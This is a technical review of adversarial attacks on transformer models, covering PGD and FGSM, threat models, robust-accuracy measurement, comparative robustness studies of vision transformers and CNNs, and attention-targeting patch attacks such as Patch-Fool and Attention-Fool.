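# Adversarial attacks on transformer models and the defences tested against them

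## What is an adversarial attack, and which parts of a transformer can it reach?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input, or to the state the model computes from that input, that makes the model give a wrong or unwanted output. An attacker might alter a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make an image classifier name the wrong animal, or swap one word in a film review so that a program labels a positive review negative. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for machine translation. Engineers now use it for text, images and the two together. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evasion" for an attack on a finished classifier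 at the time of use and "poisoning" for tampering with the data or the model during training.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason besides security to study such attacks, which is that they measure a system's worst-case behaviour. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but someone who deliberately searches for it may find it quickly.

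### The attack as an optimisation problem

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $L(f(x),y)$ is the number that training pushes down; it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. An adversarial example, in the definition that Carlini and colleagues use, is an input $x'$ that lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ under some measure $D$ and that the model gets wrong. To find one, the attacker tries to solve

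$$\max_{x'\,:\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(f(x'),y).$$

The constraint matters as much as the maximisation because, without it, the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and a model that answered "cat" would be right. The distance $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and using it assumes that a change this small does not alter the true class.

The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier chooses any wrong label. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), this means $C(x^{adv})\neq y$, where $C(x)$ is the label the classifier chooses for input $x$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier chooses a particular wrong label $y^*$, so that $C(x^{adv})=y^*$. The attacker therefore lowers the loss for $y^*$ instead of raising the loss for $y$.

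Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and changes the weights; PGD holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input and changes the input:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big).$$

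Here $x^t$ is the altered input after $t$ steps, $\theta$ is the weights, and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel value, so each value moves up or down by the step size $\alpha$. If the result is outside the permitted set, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns it to the nearest permitted point, which for a per-pixel limit means clipping each value to its allowed range. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows each pixel value to move by up to 16/255 and takes ten steps of 1.6/255. A single step of the full size $\varepsilon$ gives an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

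In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how good the approximation is by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the loss was nearly the same for each. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone will do much better than PGD. The evidence comes from small image datasets and does not rule out rare, much worse inputs that gradients do not lead to.

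### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The most common budget for images limits how much each pixel value can change, as measured by the $\ell_\infty$ norm. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to four steps, usually too little for a viewer to notice.

In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker changes only one small region of the image but can set its pixels to any values, like sticking a printed label onto a scene. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, point out that allowing any pixel value between 0 and 1 is the same as allowing any value within 0.5 of mid-grey. PGD therefore works here too, with a very large perturbation budget on very few pixels. They do not require the patch to be inconspicuous.

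Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't shift a word slightly, as they could shift a pixel value by 4/255. Instead, the attacker replaces, inserts or appends whole tokens. The budget is typically a limit on the number of changed tokens, often with a condition that the meaning stay the same. Following the gradient isn't enough to find these changes, so attackers use a discrete search over tokens.

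These budgets are chosen for convenience. Carlini and colleagues concede that $\ell_p$ limits (the family to which $\ell_\infty$ belongs) match real threats poorly, since a real attacker seldom has to keep each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They defend the limits because a model that fails under such a narrow one will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic ones. Withstanding the narrow limit does not show that a model would withstand the looser ones.

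Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, which PGD requires. A query-only attacker submits inputs and sees either a score for each class or only the winning label. Query-only attacks can work well but are far less efficient, and Carlini and colleagues treat more than 100,000 queries as unremarkable. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a surrogate model, without contacting the target, and then submits the result to the target. This relies on the tendency of different models to make the same mistakes.

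A threat model states the attacker's goal, what changes they may make and what they know. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argue that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries, even if the weights are secret. They also reject slowness as a defence, since a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

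### From pixels and words to an output

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT). Take a colour image of 224×224 pixels. The model cuts it into squares of 16×16, the image patches, and their number is

$$N=\frac{HW}{P^2}=\frac{224\cdot 224}{16^2}=196,$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image and $P$ is the side of a patch. Each patch is a list of 16×16×3 = 768 colour values. A learned matrix turns the list into a vector, and this vector is a token. The model puts one extra token in front, the class token, which makes 197, and adds a learned position vector to each, because the layers that follow would otherwise have no means of telling the top left corner from the bottom right. One image patch is about 0.5% of the picture, so an adversarial patch of that size can fill a whole token.

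BERT, a text transformer (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), processes the sentence "The film was dull" in a similar way. It splits the sentence into word pieces from a vocabulary of 30,000 and puts a classification token in front. It looks up a learned vector for each token, then adds one vector for the token's position and another that marks which of two possible input sentences it belongs to. From this point, BERT processes the sentence in nearly the same way as ViT processes the image. The base versions of both models have 12 layers and token vectors of length 768.

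Each layer starts with self-attention. Three learned matrices turn every token vector into a query, a key and a value. Stack the queries as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as the rows of $K$ and the values as the rows of $V$. Vaswani and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key and $K^{\top}$ is the transpose of $K$. For a single token $i$ this comes to

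$$b_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{b_{il}}},\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}v_j.$$

The attention logit $b_{ij}$ measures how well the query $q_i$ of token $i$ matches the key $k_j$ of token $j$. The softmax turns the logits into attention weights $a_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to 1 over all keys, indexed by $l$. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values $v_j$, weighted by $a_{ij}$. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the logits from growing with the dimension of the query and key vectors. Large logits make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which slows training and also hinders gradient attacks.

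Because the softmax is exponential, modest differences between logits become large differences between weights. If all 197 tokens of the image have equal logits, each receives about 0.5% of the attention. Raising one key's logit by 10 increases its share to about 99%.

A layer runs several such computations, or heads, side by side with different learned matrices (eight heads with $d_k=64$ in the original model) and combines their results. Then comes a feed-forward layer, which in the original design computes

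$$\mathrm{FFN}(z)=\max(0,\,zW_1+b_1)W_2+b_2$$

for each token vector $z$, with learned matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and learned offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$. It treats every token separately, so tokens exchange information only through attention. The model also adds the input of each of these two steps back to its result.

After the last layer, ViT and BERT compute their prediction from the class token's vector, such as which animal is in the photograph or whether the film review is positive. A language model that writes text uses the vector at the latest position to compute probabilities for the next token. In attention, it sets the logits of all later positions to minus infinity, so each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. An attacker who appends tokens to a prompt therefore cannot change the vectors of the tokens already there, but can affect what the model computes after the appended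 tokens.

### Convolution and recurrence

Older image models called convolutional networks (CNNs) compute each value in a layer from a small window of the layer below. With 3×3 windows, each value depends on a region three pixels wide after one layer, five after two and seven after three. Most CNNs also shrink the image between some layers, which widens this region faster, but the early layers remain local. In a ViT, self-attention is global from the first layer. Changing one image patch changes its key and value, and because every token's attention puts some weight on every key, all 197 token vectors can change at once.

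Recurrent networks, which dominated text processing before the transformer, compute a hidden state at each word from the previous hidden state and the current word. The first word of a fifty-word sentence therefore influences the last through 49 successive updates. Vaswani and colleagues compare network designs by the longest path a signal must travel between two positions. In self-attention, this path stays the same length however long the sequence is. In a recurrent network, it grows in proportion to the sequence length $n$. It grows in proportion to $n/k$ for ordinary convolutions of width $k$, and only as the logarithm of $n$ for convolutions with gaps between the positions they combine.

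"Attention Is All You Need" favours short paths between positions in a sequence because they make distant relations easier to learn. An attacker's change to the input travels along the same paths. But a CNN's final prediction can also depend on the whole image, so path length alone does not determine which design is easier to fool.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker usually controls only the input pixels or tokens, and can affect the model's intermediate quantities only through them. The attacker can still write the loss to disturb a particular intermediate quantity. In a transformer, the attention weights are the natural target, and Lovisotto and colleagues use losses on the attention logits to draw queries towards an adversarial patch.

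However, an attack that changes a model's attention may not cause a wrong answer, so its success has to be measured on the output. *In Transformer We Trust?*, a review by Mondal and Jagtap (2026), describes experiments in which Jain and colleagues replaced the attention weights of text models with very different ones and found almost no change in the prediction.

Some transformers have other parts that an attack can reach. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and a changed input can change which ones it selects. Language models also store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. An attacker who can write to this cache could alter the model's state without changing the prompt.

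### Counting successes

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For $n$ test inputs,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv})=y_i\big],$$

where $f$ now stands for the predicted label and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate counts the attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For untargeted attacks Wang and colleagues use the same sum with $\neq$ in place of $=$; for a targeted attack the condition is that the model outputs $y^*$.

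Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% only if they are calculated over the same inputs. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack causes it to misclassify 600 of those 800. The 200 images it originally misclassified stay wrong. Robust accuracy is then 20%. The attack success rate is 80% over all 1,000 images, but 75% over the 800 that the model originally classified correctly. Papers differ on which success rate they report.

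Neither number can be interpreted without the budget. At a budget of zero, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no model can do better than guessing. Researchers could get almost any accuracy between these extremes by choosing the budget, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask them to report the whole curve of accuracy against budget.

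The choice of attack matters just as much. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and over 64% against transfer attacks. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows a wider spread. They computed attacks on a CNN, ResNet-50, and tried them on a ViT, always with a budget of 16/255. An iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled the CNN 99.6% of the time and the ViT 7.5% of the time. One-step FGSM fooled the CNN much less often (49.2%) but the ViT more often (11.9%). A more recent method called GRA fooled the ViT 46.3% of the time, so testing with iterated FGSM alone would have made this ViT look nearly immune.

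Robust accuracy under any one attack is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better attack can only lower it. A defence can also score too high by accident if it makes the gradients useless to PGD without removing the adversarial examples. If attacks that use no gradients beat attacks that do, Carlini and colleagues take that as strong evidence of this fault. They also ask evaluators to run several attacks on each input and count the input as safe only if every attack fails. If two attacks each fool a model on 30% of the images, with no overlap, its robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone but 40% against the two combined.

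## Are transformers harder to fool than earlier networks?

In 2021 several groups compared vision transformers with CNNs under adversarial attack. Some found the transformers clearly more robust, while others found no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, training methods, attacks and perturbation budgets they used.

### The evidence in favour of vision transformers

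Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, tested publicly available models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by attacking 1,000 test images. They used PGD with 40 steps and AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that includes two variants of PGD and one query-only method. At their smallest budget, 0.001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a small ViT kept 55.4% accuracy under PGD and 48.1% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 with the same accuracy on unaltered images (77.6%) kept 28.2% and 13.2%, respectively.

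This budget is about a quarter of one step on the 255-step pixel scale, too small a change for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. At 0.003, AutoAttack left the ViT with 6.0% accuracy and the ResNet with 0.2%. At 0.01, about two and a half steps, both were at zero.

The ViT also had about twice as many parameters as the ResNet, and its developers had first trained it on 14 million other images. Shao and colleagues accepted such differences because, they argue, each design should be tested with the training that suits it best, and a single shared recipe could favour one design. Size and extra data do not explain the whole gap. DeiT-S, a ViT with 22 million parameters and no extra training data, kept 48.9% under PGD at the smallest budget.

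Robust accuracy also varied widely among transformers. Swin, which limits attention to local windows, scored 7.9% under AutoAttack at 0.001, lower than the ResNet-50. Putting ResNet layers in front of a ViT raised its ordinary accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but lowered its robust accuracy from 39.8% to 27.7%. ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows several design features from transformers, had a robust accuracy of 15.9%.

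Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion as Shao and colleagues in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*. With a PGD budget of 0.3/255, they measured an attack success rate of 63.6% on a ViT and 86.3% on a ResNet-50. They reported that the order could reverse at 0.1/255, where the rate was 44.9% on one ViT and 35.8% on the ResNet. This reversal appears because the success rates include images that the models already got wrong without an attack, 20.8% for this ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet. The attack itself added about 24 percentage points for the ViT and 29 for the ResNet.

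### Larger budgets and stronger attacks

In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) allowed the attacker far larger changes, up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, or roughly 8 and 16 steps out of 255. They tested ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are CNNs pre-trained at large scale like ViTs. PGD left no model with accuracy above 2%. A version of PGD that adjusts its step size reduced all 15 models to 0%, as did the Carlini and Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that ViTs offer no additional security against a white-box attacker.

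That conclusion is compatible with the results from Shao and colleagues, whose models had already fallen to about zero accuracy at a sixth of the perturbation budget that Mahmood and colleagues used on ImageNet. At the larger budget, the models' accuracies were too close to zero to rank them.

Under FGSM, the weaker attack in the same ImageNet experiment, the largest Big Transfer model kept 60.9% accuracy, a large ViT 27.9% and a ResNet-152 18.1%. PGD reduced all three to zero.

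In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) found that the ranking of models depended on the attack at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Among models trained only on the standard ImageNet set, ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, especially under PGD. Among models pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet, ResNets did better against FGSM and ViTs against PGD. They suggest the likely cause is the ViT's first layer, which converts a whole image patch in one linear step. A single gradient through that layer gives a pattern coordinated over a wide area, which helps a one-step attack like FGSM but isn't needed by a multi-step attack like PGD.

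### What happens when the training is matched

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier studies had compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million parameters to a ViT with 86 million, trained in a different way. They compared the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S and trained both on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The models' accuracy on unaltered images was 76.9% and 76.8%. When AutoAttack could change each pixel value by up to 0.001, DeiT-S was 22.1% accurate and the ResNet-50 17.8%, but both fell to zero at 4/255.

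The transformer still led in this test, but only by 4 points. Under the same attack and at the same budget, Shao and colleagues had found a lead of 30 points, with 43.1% for a public DeiT-S and 13.2% for their ResNet-50. The public DeiT-S had been trained with distillation, in which a model also learns from the outputs of another model, here a CNN. The difference between the two leads shows how much training can matter for nominally similar models.

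The well-known tie reported by Bai and colleagues comes from adversarially trained models. At 4/255, DeiT-S kept 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and the ResNet-50 kept 26.41%. They then replaced the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$ and has a corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that DeiT uses. This raised the ResNet's accuracy to 35.51%, closing the nine-point gap without using attention. The training recipes still differed, because the transformer's optimiser and strong data augmentation made the ResNet's adversarial training unstable.

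Data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, had a large effect of its own. Bai and colleagues pasted adversarial textures over up to 10% of each image, and DeiT-S kept 47.7% against the ResNet's 19.7%. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. When they gave the ResNet CutMix and random image distortions too, it reached 52.4%. (Patch attacks that exploit self-attention can also make the transformer the easier target.)

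Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) ran a larger comparison in *Robust ART* and found transformers harder to fool. They trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs with the same simple augmentation and measured worst-case robust accuracy across several attacks. At the smallest budgets, a ViT kept 22.3% accuracy, while two large CNNs, WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, kept 9.6% and 4.1%.

However, the shared recipe suited the ViT badly. Its ordinary accuracy was 66.7%, about ten points below that of a ResNet-50 trained in the same way. With a recipe designed for ViTs, this rose to 75.1%, but worst-case robust accuracy fell to 18.7%. These results support the argument by Shao and colleagues that a common recipe can still favour one architecture. Tang and colleagues also used different optimisers for the two families, because transformers fail to train with the one they used for CNNs.

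| Study | Transformer and CNN | Attack and budget | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | ViT-S/16, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | 48.1% | 13.2% |
| Shao and colleagues | ViT-S/16, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benz and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 | PGD, 0.3/255 | 36.4% | 13.7% |
| Mahmood and colleagues | ViT-L/16, ResNet-152 | FGSM, 0.062 | 27.9% | 18.1% |
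| Mahmood and colleagues | ViT-L/16, ResNet-152 | PGD, 0.062 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Bai and colleagues | DeiT-S, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| Tang and colleagues | ViT-B/16, WRN-101-2 | Worst of several, smallest budgets | 22.3% | 9.6% |

The percentages are robust accuracies. Mahmood and colleagues calculate theirs only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

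In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, some rankings reversed when only the perturbation budget changed. DeiT was more robust than ResNeXt, another CNN, under PGD at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. The studies disagree on whether extra pre-training data helps. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that it improved adversarial robustness, Shao and colleagues found no significant benefit, and Tang and colleagues found that it lowered worst-case robustness.

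### The frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to the image features these models learn. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies carry gradual changes of brightness, and the high frequencies carry fine detail such as sharp edges and grain. CNNs seem to rely more on fine detail than transformers do, and ordinary pixel attacks put much of their perturbation there.

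To test this, they computed a PGD perturbation and kept only some of its frequencies:

$$x^{adv}_{freq}=\mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x^{adv}_{pgd}-x_0)\odot M_f\big)+x_0.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image and DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which splits the perturbation into frequencies. The mask $M_f$ keeps one frequency band and sets the rest to zero, and IDCT turns the result back into pixels. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, the low-frequency part alone left a ViT with 55.8% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 59.0%. The high-frequency part alone left the ViT with 33.4% and the ResNet with 3.3%. Nearly all of the ViT's advantage was therefore against high-frequency perturbations. The ViT with ResNet layers in front fell to 7.3% in the high-frequency test, much like a CNN.

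Benz and colleagues also filtered unattacked images. Removing high frequencies hurt the CNNs more, and removing low frequencies hurt the ViTs more. Their second explanation is that a CNN detects a feature wherever it appears, so an attacker can repeat the same misleading pattern across the whole picture. They support this with a toy task with only two training images, and they themselves call the link vague.

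The filtering test by Shao and colleagues is limited because they filtered the perturbation after PGD had computed it. The low-frequency version was therefore what remained of a perturbation optimised across all frequencies. An attacker who targets low frequencies from the start might do much better against a transformer.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built such an attack. The Fourier transform describes an image by a magnitude $M$ and a phase $\phi$ for each wave: how strong the wave is and where its peaks lie. Their attack can change either of these, or the pixels directly:

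$$\tilde{X}'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{\mathrm{clip}_{0,\infty}(M\otimes\delta_{mag})\,e^{j(\phi+\delta_{phase})}\big\}+\delta_{pixel}.$$

The three $\delta$ terms are the perturbations, which the main tests apply one at a time, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The attacker then minimises $\lambda L_2(X',X)-CE(f(X'),y)$, where $X'$ is $\tilde{X}'$ with its pixel values clipped to the valid range. The first term penalises visible change, the second rewards classification error, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

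The strongest attack on the ResNets changed the pixels, while the strongest on the ViTs and Swin changed the phase. Where attack success rates were high, the transformers resisted pixel changes at least as well as the ResNets but were easier to fool through changes to phase or magnitude. When Kim and colleagues confined the phase attack to high frequencies, it became more effective against a ResNet-50 and much less effective against a ViT. They also combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. The ViT chose the class of the photograph that supplied the phases in 33.9% of cases, compared with 2.0% for the ResNet-50.

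These reversals also depend on attack strength. Kim and colleagues measured distortion by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for smaller changes; changing every pixel value by one step on the 0 to 255 scale gives about 48 decibels. Above 45 to 50 decibels, Swin was the only transformer that still did worse under phase and magnitude attacks, and all the transformers did better than the ResNets under pixel attacks. Shao and colleagues' smallest budget corresponds to at least 60 decibels, well inside the range that favours transformers.

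A model's weakness to certain frequencies depends on its training as well as its architecture. DeiT-S was more vulnerable to phase changes, like the other transformers, but when it was trained with distillation from a CNN, it was most vulnerable to pixel changes, like a ResNet.

### Text models

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (2019), Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues compared transformers with recurrent networks, an older design for processing text. According to Mahmood and colleagues' summary, they attacked a transformer for translation, as well as BERT models that judged the sentiment of a text or whether one sentence follows from another. Their algorithms searched for natural-looking changes that preserve the meaning. They concluded that self-attentive models withstand small changes better than LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, and gave a theoretical argument for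 this.

Training may also confound this comparison. Mahmood and colleagues mention a conjecture from other work that BERT owes some of its robustness to pre-training on about three billion tokens. If so, comparing BERT with a recurrent network trained only on data for one task would partly measure the effect of pre-training. The result is also weak evidence about images, where the attacks are different.

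### Newer training methods and state-space models

Many recent vision models first learn from images without labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compares ViTs and ResNets trained with two such methods, DINO and MoCo. In one PGD setting, the DINO ViT kept 51.0% accuracy and the DINO ResNet 25.7%. With MoCo, the ResNet did better, at 42.4% against 33.4% for the ViT, although a ViT of the larger "base" size reached 45.1%. Changing the attack settings could also reverse the order. The DINO ViT scored 51.4% and the DINO ResNet 24.7% in one FGSM configuration, but they scored 1.0% and 5.7% in another. These results weaken the earlier claim that ViTs are more robust by design, since the training method alone can determine which architecture is more robust.

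State-space models such as Mamba are a newer alternative to both designs. They read image patches in sequence and carry information forward in a hidden state, somewhat like a recurrent network, so the computation they need grows only in proportion to the number of patches. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (2025) applied the same DINO pre-training to a ViT, a Mamba model and a model with a simplified, linear form of attention. The ViT was the most accurate on images that differ from the training data, such as sketches, and Mamba came second. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found that the smallest VMamba, another state-space model, led by 5.8 points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs. The base-size versions were only about one point better than the best transformers of that size, or worse.

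Neither of these results shows which models better resist deliberate attack, and accuracy on unusual photographs is a poor guide to that. In the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, CNNs did better on naturally degraded images, while transformers did better against adversarial attacks.

Comparisons of model robustness need to specify the attack, the perturbation budget and the training recipe. ViTs with ordinary training often withstand very small pixel changes better than ResNets, but this advantage disappears at 4/255, a standard test budget, so it is no reason to choose a ViT for security.

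## How can a small part of an image capture a vision transformer's attention?

Most of the attacks compared above change every pixel of an image slightly. An adversarial patch changes only a small region, but it is well suited to attacking a ViT because a single token can receive nearly all of the attention.

Among 197 tokens with equal attention logits, each key has a weight of about 0.005. Suppose the attacker raises the logit of one key by $\Delta$ and leaves the other 196 alone. The weight of that key becomes

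$$a=\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+196}.$$

Raising the logit by 5 gives the token a weight of about 0.43. Raising it by 8 gives a weight of about 0.94, so the token's value vector makes up about 94% of the query's output. The attacker also influences that value vector, because the model computes it from the same token as the key.

The same key can also draw most of the attention from the other queries. The model compares all 197 queries with this key, so if they point in roughly the same direction, moving the key in that direction raises its logit for every query. In a head with $d_k=64$, raising a logit by 8 requires raising the dot product by 64, since the model divides by $\sqrt{64}=8$. If the logits rise enough, almost every token receives the same vector from this head. The layer's other heads and the step that adds each token's earlier vector back in limit the damage.

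### Attacking the most attended image patch

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, noticed that ordinary PGD hardly disturbs a ViT's attention. After 20 steps with a budget of 0.003, the attention maps of DeiT-S still looked much as they did for the original image. Their attack therefore rewrites one image patch, with no limit on the size of the change:

$$\max_{p,\,E}\; J(X+\mathbb{1}_p\odot E,\;y).$$

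Here $X$ is the image as a list of image patches, $E$ is the change, $J$ is the loss and $y$ is the correct label. The mask $\mathbb{1}_p$ restricts the change to image patch $p$.

The attack starts by choosing $p$. For each token $j$ in layer $l$, it adds up the attention weights that the token receives from every query $i$ in every head $h$:

$$s_j^{(l)}=\sum_{h,i}a_j^{(l,h,i)}.$$

The attack by Fu and colleagues picks the token that receives the most total attention in layer 5. They prefer an early layer because each token there still mostly represents its own part of the image, while tokens in later layers combine information from different parts.

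The attack then optimises the pixels of that image patch. Its loss combines the usual classification loss $J_{CE}$ with the total attention that the chosen token receives, summed over the layers:

$$J=J_{CE}+\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h,i}a_p^{(l,h,i)},\qquad \alpha=0.002.$$

The two parts can pull in different directions, since a change that attracts attention may also make the correct class more likely. Write $g_c$ for the gradient of the classification loss and $g_l$ for the gradient of the attention loss in layer $l$. If their dot product is positive, the attack uses both as they are. Otherwise it replaces $g_l$ with

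$$g_l'=g_l-\frac{g_c\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c.$$

This removes the part of $g_l$ that opposes $g_c$. The remainder is perpendicular to $g_c$, so a small step along it does not change the classification loss. The attack repeats the update 250 times with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value.

In a test on DeiT-B, a bigger version of DeiT-S, an attack using the classification loss alone left 22.1% robust accuracy. Adding the attention loss without the correction weakened the attack, leaving 63.5%, while adding it with the correction left 19.0%. The corrected attention loss therefore improved the attack by about three points, and most of the damage came from being able to rewrite a whole image patch.

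Even so, this freedom reversed the usual robustness ranking of transformers and CNNs. Fu and colleagues attacked ResNets in the same way, except that they chose the square whose pixels had the largest gradients, because a ResNet has no attention weights. Attacking one square left DeiT-S with 6.3% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 24.0%. Under PGD with a budget of 0.001, DeiT-S had kept 53.7% and ResNet-50 35.0%. Attacking a random square instead left DeiT-S with 7.4% and ResNet-50 with 31.6%, so the choice of square mattered less for the transformer.

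Fu and colleagues used two variants of Patch-Fool to find where the ranking reverses. Mild Patch-Fool limits how much each pixel value may change, and Sparse Patch-Fool limits how many pixels may change. An image patch contains 256 pixels.

| What the attacker may change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 0.001 (PGD) | 53.7% | 35.0% |
| One image patch, by up to 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
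| One image patch, by up to 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| One image patch, without limit | 6.3% | 24.0% |
| About 25 pixels in one image patch | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 250 pixels in one image patch | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| About 250 pixels anywhere in the image | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The last two rows allow the same number of changed pixels. The transformer is easier to attack than the CNN when those pixels are concentrated in one image patch, but harder when they are scattered. The transformer's weakness appears when the attacker can make large changes to most of a single token.

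### Why ordinary gradients neglect attention

A second attack, Attention-Fool, comes with an explanation of why PGD leaves attention alone. Lovisotto and colleagues write the output of one head as $A(X)XW_V$, where $X$ now stacks the token vectors, $A(X)$ is the matrix of attention weights and $W_V$ turns tokens into values. By the product rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_X\big(A(X)XW_V\big)=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))X+A(X)1_X\big]W_V,$$

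where $1_X$ is a matrix of ones with the shape of $X$. The first term describes how a change in a token alters the attention weights. The second describes how it alters the values while the weights stay fixed.

Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the first term to the second on 100 images. In most layers of the ViTs and DeiTs, the median ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08, so the first term was typically about 20 times smaller. PGD follows the sum of the two terms, so it treats the attention weights almost as constants.

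Because of the softmax, an adversarial patch that starts with little attention gives projected gradient descent (PGD) almost no signal that more attention would help. The derivative of an attention weight $a$ with respect to its own logit is $a(1-a)$, which is at most 0.25, when $a=0.5$, and falls to about 0.06 when $a=0.94$ and about 0.005 when $a=0.005$.

In the last layers, the two terms are closer in size. The ratio in layer 12 was 0.25 for ViT-B and 0.47 for the smaller ViT-S. To reach the pixels, however, the gradient must still pass back through all the earlier layers, where the first term is small. (Some attackers discard the first term altogether, because this helps a perturbation transfer to other models.)

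Patch-Fool's attention loss is subject to the same problem because it adds up attention weights, which the model computes after the softmax. Attention-Fool applies its loss to the logits:

$$\mathcal{L}_{kq}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}B^{hl}_{j i^*}.$$

The attacker maximises the average of the logits $B^{hl}_{ji^*}$ over all $n$ queries, where $B^{hl}_{ji^*}$ is the logit between query $j$ and key $i^*$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $i^*$ is the token that the adversarial patch covers. The gradient of this average with respect to each logit is $1/n$, regardless of the attention weight.

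The attacker does not know in advance which of a model's many heads are weakest, so Attention-Fool combines the losses of the heads in each layer with a smooth maximum, $\log\sum_h e^{\mathcal{L}^{hl}}$, and then combines the layers in the same way. This gives more weight to the heads and layers where the attack is already working. A variant uses only the class token's query. In both versions, the attacker adds the result to the classification loss.

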